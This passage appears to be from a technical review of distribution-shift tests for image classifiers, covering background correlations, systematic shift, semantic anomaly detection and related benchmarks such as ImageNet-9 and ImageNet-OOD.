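In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe each image by a list of attributes, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. Their test sets contain every combination of attribute values equally often, and their three shifts are ways a training set can depart from this. With a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training. With low-data drift, some values are much rarer in training than in the test. With unseen data shift, some values are missing from training.

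Unseen data shift is the closest match to the non-systematic test. Wiles and colleagues add the condition that training must include at least two values of the attribute, since a model that has seen only one colour has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant. The coloured digits meet this condition, with nineteen training colours. Unlike the non-systematic test, however, Wiles and colleagues' test sets also include the familiar values. If the nineteen training colours and ten new ones were evenly mixed in a test, only 34% of the images would have a new colour, and the average score would hide much of the fall in performance on those images.

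The systematic test resembles their spurious correlation, but an even mixture keeps some of the usual pairings of digit and colour. If the test used the nine biasing colours equally often for every digit, one image in nine would still have the colour usually paired with its digit, and the colour-only classifier would score 11.1% instead of 0%. None of the four tests corresponds to low-data drift. The closest match is the minority group, whose colours each appear in 2% of the training images, compared with almost 9% for each biasing colour.

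Xu and Jaakkola also distinguish three shifts. In their label-uncorrelated shift, only the dummy factor changes, as in the experiment described above. The changed factor can take new values in the test images, as in the non-systematic test. However, the non-systematic test changes a factor that predicted the label in training, which the dummy factor never did.

Their label-correlated shift is close to the systematic test. In training, 90% of the SceneCOCO objects in one set of images appear in their usual scene, as do between 50% and 80% in another set. In the test, each object gets a random scene, so about one in ten still has its usual scene. A more important difference from Ahmed and colleagues' training data is that the exceptions in SceneCOCO get random scenes, which can be the usual scenes of other classes, so the network sees some objects on the "wrong" background during training.

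The combined shift changes both factors at once, which none of the four tests does. All the methods that Xu and Jaakkola compared did worse when the dummy factor changed as well. A new colour that does little harm on its own can therefore reduce performance further when the network also relies on the scene.

Neither scheme has a counterpart to the semantic anomaly test, because both measure how often a model labels objects correctly, and an unknown object has no correct label among the known classes.

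### Whether training methods rank differently

If new backgrounds and swapped backgrounds expose different weaknesses, a training method might help with one but not the other. Ye and colleagues compared standard training with fifteen alternatives on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above the error range of standard training and lost a point if its accuracy was below that range.

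No method beat standard training under both diversity shift and correlation shift. MMD, which makes features from different training sources follow similar distributions, scored +2 under diversity shift and −1 under correlation shift. RSC had the same scores, and SagNet scored +1 and −2. VREx penalises differences in average error between training sources, and GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with larger errors. Both scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

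The reversal is weaker than these scores suggest. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the error range of standard training was 0.0 after rounding, so MMD gained a point for scoring 81.7% against standard training's 81.5%. MMD's average over the four diversity datasets was lower than standard training's, at 69.7% against 70.5%, because it did badly on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. VREx gained its point under correlation shift entirely because of the two-class Colored MNIST, where it scored 56.3% and standard training 29.9%. On the other two datasets, which contain photographs of faces, animals and vehicles, it was within the error range. Ye and colleagues warn against concluding from the scores that one method is definitely better than another, and note that no method beat standard training by a large margin on these photographs.

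Ye and colleagues also chose the final models differently for the two groups. For three of the four diversity datasets, they used held-out images from the training sources. For Colored MNIST and the faces, they used images from the test distribution, because a model can be accurate on the training sources but inaccurate under correlation shift. Some of the difference in ranking could therefore come from model selection. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and also found that the best method varied between datasets and shifts. This supports the general conclusion but does not confirm any particular ranking.

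Later papers provide evidence on parts of this result but do not repeat the comparison. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that CORAL, another method that aligns features between training sources, did worse than standard training on Terra Incognita and failed to handle the changed association in Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. CORAL scored 38.3% on Terra Incognita, against 42.6% for standard training, and 30.0% on Colored MNIST, against 29.9%. However, the 2025 paper mainly promotes a new method, and all its models were selected using images from the test distribution.

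Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only diversity shift, using their tables with missing regions. They compared LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves for single variables and pairs of variables. When the test moved to the missing region, the smooth model lost less accuracy on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but excluding two datasets lowers this to about 0.10. A smooth curve gives a reasonable guess in a gap if the true relationship is smooth there too. This advantage need not carry over to changed associations.

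## Systematic shift: known objects on another class's background

In the systematic shift test, each object appears on the biasing background of a different class, chosen at random from the other eight, so the object and the background are both familiar. The digit test contains blue 3s and red 8s, and the COCO-on-Places test contains boats in canyons and zebras in ball pits. Ahmed and colleagues write that they sample these backgrounds "with intent to confuse". A network that relies on colour has no learned answer for an orange 3, but it has learned to classify a blue 3 as an 8, because every blue digit in training was an 8.

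Only the combination of object and background is new, so the change is almost entirely a correlation shift. Unlike in the non-systematic test, an unfamiliar colour cannot explain a fall in accuracy. The training set has none of these object-background combinations to contradict the colour rule.

### Accuracy below chance

The table gives the average accuracy of standard training over five runs. The last column is the non-systematic score minus the systematic score.

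| Dataset | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 53.26% | 38.72% ± 2.27 | 14.5 points |
| COCO-on-Colours | 26.81% | 1.10% ± 0.36 | 25.7 points |
| COCO-on-Places | 45.25% | 29.18% ± 1.24 | 16.1 points |

On COCO-on-Colours, the network correctly classifies about ten of the 900 test images. A network that recognised no objects and guessed among the nine classes would get about 100 right, so poor recognition cannot explain the low score. To score so far below chance, a network must consistently avoid the right answer, as it would by naming the class that usually goes with the background.

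The score also limits how often the network can be ignoring the background. If the network does at least as well as guessing (11.1%) on the images where the background plays no part, those images make up at most 1.10/11.1, or about 10%, of the total, so the background affects the answer on at least nine images in ten. If the network recognises objects at least as well on the images where it ignores the background as it does on new colours (26.81%), such images make up at most about 4% of the total.

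The other two scores are above chance, so they don't show that the background decides nearly every answer. But the digit network correctly classifies only 38.72% of digits in another digit's colour, compared with at least 98.0% of the minority group, whose colours are familiar but uninformative. The shapes are equally easy in both cases and no colour is new, so the fall of at least 59 points must come from what the network learned about the colours. The same comparison isn't possible for COCO-on-Places, but there the network scores 16.1 points lower on another class's scene than on an unfamiliar one.

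### A model with two rules

The earlier model of in-distribution accuracy, which is not from the paper, can also relate the two shifted scores. A network goes by the background on a share q of the images and otherwise by the object, with accuracy a. Going by an unfamiliar background amounts to guessing among K classes, which is right 1/K of the time. Therefore:

systematic-shift accuracy = (1 − q) × a

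non-systematic accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q/K

The gap between them is q/K. With nine classes, it cannot exceed 1/9, or 11.1 points, but all three observed gaps are larger.

The systematic scores lower the limit further. A network that gets 38.72% of the swapped digits right can be relying on colour for at most 61.28% of them, so its gap should be at most 6.8 points, but the observed gap is 14.5. The limit is 11.0 points for COCO-on-Colours, where the observed gap is 25.7, and 7.9 points for COCO-on-Places, where it is 16.1.

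The mistake is to assume that q is the same in both tests. The network must go by the object more often when the background is unfamiliar. To estimate how much more often, let r be the share of images on which it goes by an unfamiliar background, and assume, as before, that it always goes by the object in the minority group. Three scores then determine three unknowns:

in-distribution accuracy = a + 0.8 × q × (1 − a)

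systematic-shift accuracy = (1 − q) × a

non-systematic accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r/9

| Dataset | Skill with objects (a) | Goes by another class's background (q) | Goes by an unfamiliar background (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 99% | 61% | 52% |
| COCO-on-Colours | 56% | 98% | 65% |
| COCO-on-Places | 66% | 56% | 38% |

By this estimate, the COCO-on-Colours network stops relying on the background for about a third of the images when the background is a new flat colour. The digit network changes much less, and still classifies by colour about half the time when the colour is new.

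These numbers are only an illustration. The model has as many unknowns as there are scores, so a good fit is no evidence for it. The model also assumes that objects are equally easy to recognise on every background. If new backgrounds made them harder to recognise, r would have to be even lower to produce the same scores. A better check would be to count how often the networks give each wrong answer. If the model is right, then in nearly all its errors on swapped colours, the digit network should answer with the digit that usually has that colour.

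### Random classes and the worst group

Researchers use "adversarial" for backgrounds ranging from mildly unhelpful to the worst a search can find. The systematic test is at the mild end, because it draws the background's wrong class at random and averages over all the draws.

That average can hide large differences between wrong classes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured these differences in ImageNet photographs. They pasted cut-out objects onto scenes from which they had erased the original object. They ranked the pairings by how dissimilar the two classes were, which they measured by comparing the weights that ten trained networks used to recognise each class. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar pairs than for the most similar ones.

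This trend is an average and depends on how one measures dissimilarity. Distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave a different curve. In some scenes, more often human environments than natural ones, objects became easier to recognise as dissimilarity increased. The trend may also be irrelevant to COCO-on-Places, which pairs objects with backgrounds artificially. Buses resemble trucks, for example, but the ball pits behind the buses do not resemble the building facades behind the trucks.

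A stricter approach is to report only the worst combination of class and background. The experimenter divides the test images into groups, one for each class y and background b, and takes the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over y and b of accuracy(y, b)

Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues created, is a common dataset for this measure. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) summarises the finding that relying on the background harms accuracy in small groups where the usual association fails, such as land birds on water. Waterbirds has only two classes, so the wrong background for a land bird is always water. Unlike the blue 3, this combination occurs in the training set, although rarely, so a network trained on Waterbirds has seen evidence against the background rule.

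The nine classes in COCO-on-Colours give 72 mismatched combinations of object and background, with about 12 test images each. Since the network gets only about ten images right in total, at least 60 of the 72 groups must have 0% accuracy. The worst-group score would therefore be 0%, and would stay there even if the network improved on dozens of groups. A single image also changes a group's accuracy by about 8 points. The average is more useful for groups this small, although it would not reveal that a network failed on one combination.

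### Noise or Signal

Xiao and colleagues studied how much ordinary image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then made seven altered versions. For most of these, they separated the object from its background with a program called GrabCut and removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand.

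The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network, on each of the eight versions. Its training set, which Xiao and colleagues call IN-9L, is a larger collection of unaltered photographs from the same nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unaltered | unaltered | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from an image of the same class | 89.9% |
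| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | cut out | from an image of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unaltered | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unaltered | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a repeated strip of background | unaltered | 43.6% |

Their main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. They use Mixed-Same as the baseline because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy on their own. Both mixed versions have these flaws, so the subtraction cancels most of their effect.

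The gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on IN-9L, and 6 to 14 points for five trained on all of ImageNet. For the ResNet-50, it was 14.3 points after training on IN-9L and 6.0 after ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this difference but left it unexplained. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

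Mixed-Rand is slightly easier than the systematic shift test, because about one background in nine still comes from the object's own class. Mixed-Next is closer to that test, since every background comes from a wrong class. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L loses 18.7 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Next, compared with 14.3 from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. This is still far from the near-total failure on COCO-on-Colours. In real photographs, a background is a less reliable clue than a colour that occurs with only one class, so a network gains less from depending on it.

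Backgrounds in ImageNet are nevertheless informative. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on images without objects scored around 40 to 50% on the original photographs, where guessing would give 11.1%. The networks trained normally on IN-9L scored 41 to 46% on Only-BG-T, compared with 12 to 21% for those trained on ImageNet. Scenery doesn't account for all of this accuracy. The size of the removed rectangle shows how large the object was, and a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on images with no object.

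A network trained on the original photographs classified about 35% of the test images correctly only when they had their own background, and misclassified 3% because of their background. This is expected when the test photographs have the same associations between objects and backgrounds as the training photographs.

More accurate ImageNet models did better both on backgrounds alone and on objects with mismatched backgrounds, and their background gap tended to be smaller. Xiao and colleagues conclude that better models extract more information from backgrounds but are less easily misled by them.

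### Searching for the worst background

The most severe test in *Noise or Signal* pairs each object with many backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. An object counts toward this figure even if only one background out of thousands has this effect, so the figure does not measure how often a wrong background causes this error.

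A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much the search contributes. Suppose it covers all 3,600 test backgrounds from the eight other classes, and each flips a given object's label independently with probability p. The share of objects with at least one successful background is then 1 − (1 − p)^3600, which reaches 87.5% when p is only about 1 in 1,700. Real backgrounds vary widely in their effect. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for up to 52% of the objects from other classes, while most insect backgrounds did so much less often. Xiao and colleagues' result shows that damaging backgrounds exist for most objects, but gives little indication of how often a network would encounter one.

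Searching separately for each network also gives each one a different test set, so their scores are not comparable. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, avoids this by searching once for a hard rule that applies to whole classes, such as "put every truck on the sea". Li used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, which allow 40,320 one-to-one pairings. Li then used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing and the other half to test it on new photographs.

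For the 14 test classifiers that passed a check for pasting effects, accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose the most. Most of the loss came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and the lower bound on that drop was below the 3-point margin that Li set for a meaningful effect.

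The classifiers used to choose the pairing were 51 points less accurate on airplanes in front of buildings than on airplanes against plain grey, but only 4 points less accurate when the background was clouds. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. Harmful combinations are not necessarily rare. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, whereas the sea appears in 2% of its truck photographs.

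### Later scores on the Backgrounds Challenge

Xiao and colleagues published the ImageNet-9 test images as the Backgrounds Challenge, and researchers still use them. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three networks that learned from images paired with text. It keeps each network fixed and trains only a final layer on the original ImageNet-9 photographs.

| Network | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
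|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 points |

These gaps are slightly narrower than the 13 to 22 points for the networks trained on IN-9L in 2020. The paper reports that LeVLJEPA lost the least accuracy, but it measures the loss relative to accuracy on the original photographs, so the figure includes any accuracy lost to cutting and pasting. SigLIP's background gap is marginally smaller than LeVLJEPA's.

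*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports its smallest gap, 2.4 points, for a network called iFAM. In the same comparison, DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, did worse than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. Some networks trained to avoid biases had slightly smaller gaps than usual but much lower accuracy on the individual versions. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a network performs well, because the network may do badly on both mixed versions.

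In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 models on a related measure called object focus, which reflects how much accuracy falls when the background comes from another class. A higher score means less reliance on the background. A ResNet-50 scored 0.93, CLIP-L/14 scored 0.94 and EVA02-B/14 scored 0.97. Networks that had learned from unlabelled images averaged 0.88 when researchers trained only their last layer, compared with 0.93 for comparable networks with ordinary training. Another group, in which researchers retrained the whole network, averaged 0.95. The weak result for DINOv2 may therefore be partly due to how researchers adapt such networks to a task.

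All these comparisons use averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. A 6-point gap could mean that 6% of the objects became unrecognisable, or that 10% did while another 4% became recognisable. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to separate these cases by matching each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same place and at the same size.

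### Systematicity in language and in images

The test's name goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it requires thoughts to have parts that each contribute roughly the same meaning in every combination. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza et al., 2025) traces how researchers later turned this idea into tests for neural networks.

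One of the best-known tests is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018. A network must translate 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", into sequences of actions. In one version, the network sees a verb such as "run" only by itself during training, but sees other verbs in longer commands. It must then translate "run twice and jump".

In these examples, every part affects the right answer. "Mary loves John" means something different from "John loves Mary", and "run twice" calls for different actions from "run". In the systematic shift test, the right answer for a 3 is "3" in any colour. A network without colour information could therefore pass the digit test, even though it could not distinguish a blue 3 from a red one. Passing requires a network to disregard colour, whereas systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense requires it to combine the parts.

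The new combinations are also simple. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, with each word in a position it has occupied before. It has strong systematicity if it can also handle familiar words in new positions. A blue 3 requires weak systematicity at most, since blue is still the colour of the ink and the 3 is still the shape. Vegner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about several existing image tests, in which colour always fills a shape and never applies only to its outline. They caution that the scale may not fit images well, because there is no agreed grammar of pictures.

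Omran and Schiele (2022), in *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation Through the Appropriate Lens?*, propose a related requirement called systematic robustness. They leave certain combinations of class and image attribute out of training and then test on them. For instance, a network might be trained on rotated dogs but only upright cats, then tested on rotated cats. In *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*, they argue that a network should not have to learn to cope with rotation separately for every class. They found that corrupted images, rotations and abstract drawings may be harder for networks than earlier results suggested.

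Passing a test of this sort would show that the network can transfer what it learned about rotation from dogs to cats. In the systematic shift test, by contrast, each biasing colour occurs with only one digit in training. To pass, the network would have to learn from the ten shared colours that ink colour in general does not matter, and apply this to colours that have always identified a digit.

### What passing or failing would prove

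Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns a network's answers, from representational systematicity, which concerns how the network encodes the parts internally. The systematic shift test measures only behaviour. A high score would show that these particular backgrounds no longer lead the network to misclassify the object, but not that the network stores object and background separately or recognises the object by its shape. For example, a network could classify a zebra correctly by its stripes, which are still there after the zebra is pasted onto a new background.

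Even the behavioural conclusion holds only if the combinations in the test are absent from training. Ahmed and colleagues did not add their validation images to the training set, partly because training on examples with swapped backgrounds improves the systematic score considerably.

A low score also does not show whether the network failed to recognise the object or recognised it and still answered with the background's class. Vegner and colleagues compare the second case to that of a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but does not show it in a particular experiment. The digit network must be closer to that case, since it classifies the same shapes almost perfectly in the ten shared colours.

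Bersch and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. They decoded a class from each patch and compared these classes with the network's final answer. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object, but the final answer did not reflect this. Using the evidence from the patches to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although they measured this gain on the same images they had analysed. Most of the fall in accuracy on more dissimilar backgrounds came from images in which few patches indicated the correct object.

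## Semantic anomaly: unknown objects on known backgrounds

The semantic anomaly test puts an object from a held-out class on a familiar biasing background, such as a 0 in the red associated with 3s or a motorcycle on a beach. The network has no correct answer to give, so the test measures its confidence instead of its accuracy.

A confidence of 0.6 can only be judged high or low by comparison, so the test also needs images of known objects, called the normal images. The choice of these images strongly affects the score.

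### The ranking and its scale

Ahmed and colleagues use the non-systematic test set as the normal images, so the network has to be less confident about a red 0 than about an orange 3. They rank the images from lowest to highest confidence and score the ranking by its average precision. Precision at a given position is the proportion of anomalies among the images up to and including that position. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the anomalies' positions. If a list of five images has anomalies in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision is 75%.

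For the COCO datasets, there are 100 anomalies and 900 normal images, and the ratio for the digits is almost the same. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 10%. In the worst possible ranking, all 900 normal images come first, so the precision at the k-th anomaly is k/(900 + k). The lowest possible score is therefore

(1/100) × Σ k/(900 + k), for k from 1 to 100, or about 5.2%.

A classifier that used only colour would be almost certain that a red 0 was a 3. If it were also less certain about every new colour, it would produce this worst ranking.

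### Scores below chance

The table gives the average precision of standard training over five runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is based on pairing every anomaly with every normal image. It gives the smallest share of these pairs in which the anomaly must have the higher confidence for the average precision to be so low.

| Dataset | Average precision | Pairs in which the anomaly has the higher confidence |
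|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 7.70% ± 0.23 | at least 57% |
| COCO-on-Colours | 5.47% ± 0.08 | at least 88% |
| COCO-on-Places | 9.21% ± 0.21 | at least 49% |

All three scores are below chance, and the score for COCO-on-Colours is almost the lowest possible. A ranking that put one motorcycle first and the other 99 last would score higher, at 6.2%. On this dataset, the network is usually more confident about a motorcycle on a familiar colour than about a known object on a new colour. The same is true of the digits, by a smaller margin.

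The result for COCO-on-Places is less clear. Average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where the images with the lowest confidence are. A ranking can therefore score as little as 9.0% even when the anomaly has lower confidence than the normal image in half of the pairs. The 9.21% shows that few motorcycles are among the images with the lowest confidence, but not that the model is generally more confident on motorcycles than on normal images.

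### What lowers the score

The score can fall because a familiar background raises the network's confidence in an unknown object or because a new background lowers its confidence in a known one, and the protocol does not separate these effects. Comparing the same anomalies with known objects on familiar backgrounds would remove the second effect, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report this comparison. They chose the harder version because they wanted the network to remain confident when only the background changes and to lose confidence when the object changes.

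The score therefore measures background robustness and novelty detection together. A network that ignores the background and uses only shapes may still score poorly, because it may confidently classify a 0 as a 6. A high score is possible, though, since one of the other training methods in the paper scored 89.42% on the digits.

The network also misclassifies many of the normal images. After standard training, it gets about 47% of the digits and 73% of the objects in COCO-on-Colours wrong on new backgrounds. Low confidence is appropriate for these images, but it lowers the score because it ranks them as more anomalous than the actual anomalies. Separate scores for correctly and incorrectly classified normal images would show how much this affects the result.

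### The argument for flagging only semantic differences

The test builds on a 2019 argument by Ahmed and Courville, which starts from the premise that the task determines which differences between images are semantic. In object recognition, differences in the camera or in image compression are irrelevant, so a recogniser should keep working when they change. A new class of object is relevant because every answer the recogniser can give is wrong. A detector should therefore flag objects from new classes, but not images that differ only in camera or compression.

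The usual tests did not measure this ability. Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and used images from a different dataset, such as house numbers or scenes, as the anomalies. Ahmed and Courville object that every dataset has quirks from the way people collected and processed the images, and that a detector can succeed by recognising those quirks. Some of the supposed anomalies also showed familiar objects. TinyImageNet, for example, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also classes in CIFAR-10.

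To support their case, they built a detector that models only the colours of individual pixels and so cannot represent an object. Its average precision was between 96.84% and 99.77% on four of the five standard tests. On the fifth, which used patches of scenes, it scored only 58.06%, but a simple measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%. When the anomalies were a held-out class of CIFAR-10, the pixel detector scored 11.17%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

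Ahmed and Courville recommend this hold-out design. For each class, the researcher trains a classifier on all the other classes and uses the omitted class as the anomaly. The known and anomalous images then come from the same dataset and share most of its quirks. Ahmed and Courville applied the design to CIFAR-10, to the similar dataset STL-10 and to five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. The groups reflect practical uses such as spotting an undiscovered species. The table gives the average precision of the confidence score for networks with ordinary training and for networks that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated.

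| Dataset | Chance | Ordinary training | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.92% | 40.22% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 21.07% | 24.41% |
| Hounds | 8.33% | 23.92% | 24.66% |
| Cars | 10% | 21.54% | 21.66% |
| Snakes | 11.11% | 18.62% | 20.23% |
| Spiders | 16.67% | 21.20% | 22.90% |
| Fungi | 16.67% | 42.56% | 44.19% |

Ordinary training scores above chance in every row. The STL-10 network has almost the same design as the one that scored below chance on the COCO datasets in 2021. The comparison is rough because the images are different, but it suggests that such networks can detect unknown classes to some extent when the backgrounds are not misleading.

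The rotation task was meant to encourage more semantic features, and also raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.03% to 96.83%. But higher accuracy does not always come with better detection. When Ahmed and Courville hid a random square near the centre of each training image, accuracy rose to 96.27%, while average precision fell slightly to 34.41%. That fall is smaller than the variation between runs, so it shows at most that detection did not improve along with accuracy.

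Results also depend on which class is held out of training. In CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 49.11% when the unknown class was deer but only 14.13% when it was automobiles. Ahmed and Courville warn that testing with only one anomalous class may favour a method that exploits a bias in the images. The 2021 experiments nevertheless hold out only one class per dataset, and those classes, zeros and motorcycles, may be easier or harder to detect than others.

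A detector could flag images of a held-out class from their backgrounds alone, since people usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track. The 2021 test removes this shortcut by showing anomalies only on backgrounds that the network associates with known classes.

### Why average precision

Many papers on anomaly detection report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks ahead of a randomly chosen normal image. Its chance level is always 50%. Ahmed and Courville prefer precision because anomalies are usually rare and AUROC does not reflect how rare they are.

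Suppose a detector flags 90% of anomalies and 10% of normal images. With 100 anomalies and 900 normal images, it raises 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so its precision is 50%. With 100 anomalies and 90,000 normal images, it raises 90 correct warnings and 9,000 false ones, so its precision drops to about 1%. AUROC is the same in both cases, although in the second the detector would be almost useless to someone who has to check every warning.

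However, average precision has a different chance level for each mixture of images. The score for spiders, for instance, is higher than the score for snakes but closer to chance. AUROC is easier to compare between datasets, and the later studies below use it.

### Whether to warn about any unfamiliar image

Ahmed and Courville say that an object recogniser should work in new settings, but many existing networks do not. Users of those networks may want a warning about any unfamiliar image, even if the object in it belongs to a known class.

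An experiment by Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, supports this objection. They trained networks to recognise 300 kinds of object in five styles of image, then tested them on the same kinds of object in a sixth style. When the new style was Quickdraw, which consists of rough line drawings, the network named only 14.5% of the objects correctly. Its confidence separated these drawings from familiar images with an AUROC of 80.4%. For clip art, accuracy was 61.7% and AUROC was 53.0%. A warning about the Quickdraw images would have been useful, even though they contain no unknown objects.

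This is the idea behind failure detection, in which a detector should flag any image the network misclassifies, whatever the reason. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) contrasts this with detecting new classes. The dispute is partly about whether to judge a detector alongside the network as it is or as it should be. If the network cannot recognise a boat in a canyon, a warning prevents a mistake, but flagging every such boat is no substitute for recognising it.

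Researchers use several names for these tasks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes two fields that developed mostly in isolation. In open-set recognition, a network must classify known objects and reject unknown ones, which usually come from held-out classes of the same dataset. In out-of-distribution detection, it must detect images from a different distribution, which usually come from another dataset. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) describes full-spectrum detection, which adds known objects in new styles and requires the detector to accept them.

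| Task | Known object in a new setting | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | usually not tested | flag |
| Out-of-distribution detection | depends on the benchmark | flag |
| Full-spectrum detection | accept | flag |
| Failure detection | flag if misclassified | flag |

The semantic anomaly test is closest to full-spectrum detection but harder, because every normal image has a new background and every anomaly has a familiar one. A typical full-spectrum test also includes known objects in familiar settings, which are easier to accept as normal.

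The task may matter more for interpreting a detection method's score than for choosing the method. Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well on one field's standard tests tend to do well on the other's. However, for networks trained on small images, the average AUROC of the confidence score was higher when the anomalies came from other datasets (93.41%) than when they were held-out classes (88.90%).

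### ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues asked whether detectors respond to new classes or to other changes in the images. They distinguished semantic shift, in which the classes are new, from covariate shift, in which the images look different but the correct labels stay the same. A new background is an example of covariate shift.

Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images come from the larger ImageNet collection, so they are similar in style to the training images. Yang and colleagues removed classes that overlapped in meaning with the known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also excluded all living things, because the category system treats them inconsistently, so the results may not apply to new species. They spent about 26 hours checking classes and images by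 hand.

They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC of five of the detectors for separating the new classes from four kinds of normal image. Energy combines the network's raw scores for all classes. The last three use the features in its next-to-last layer.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Art and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
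| Confidence | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

In the last two columns, all nine detectors scored below 50%, so they tended to treat a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. The 2021 experiments showed the same reversal, but the match is not exact because a sketch changes the object's appearance as well as its background.

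Confidence, the oldest of the nine scores, did best in all three columns with altered images. Replacing it with one of these newer detectors would therefore probably not improve the 2021 results. The newer detectors had looked better on an earlier benchmark, OpenImage-O, where ASH-B scored 90.1% and confidence 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, none of them beat confidence by as much as one point.

Sketches might simply differ more from ordinary photographs than the new classes do. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure distance from the training images, then divided the artistic renditions and the new classes into 100 subsets each by that distance. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and another detector, ReAct, responded more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes.

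They also tested networks with random weights. Since these networks are untrained, the detectors should have no basis for rating one image as more familiar than another, and AUROC should be about 50%. It was around 50% for the new classes. But the detectors tended to flag blurred images and rate noisy ones as familiar, which shows that their scores can depend on image quality even without any training data.

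The same confidence values are much better at detecting failures. With sketches as the normal images, the AUROC of confidence rises from 46.4% to 76.8% if misclassified sketches also count as images to flag. This supports the earlier concern about COCO-on-Colours, where the network misclassifies most of the normal images. The low anomaly score there may come partly from appropriately low confidence on those images.

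### Defining a semantic difference

Long and colleagues object that "semantic" is too vague to determine what counts as an anomaly. If a training set includes dogs, a sketch of a dog or a dog of an unfamiliar breed could be either normal or anomalous. They propose a definition based on the classes in the training set. In the simplest version, each class i forms a cloud of points around a centre μi. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that can be built from the differences between the centres:

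S = span(μ1 − μ2, …, μk−1 − μk)

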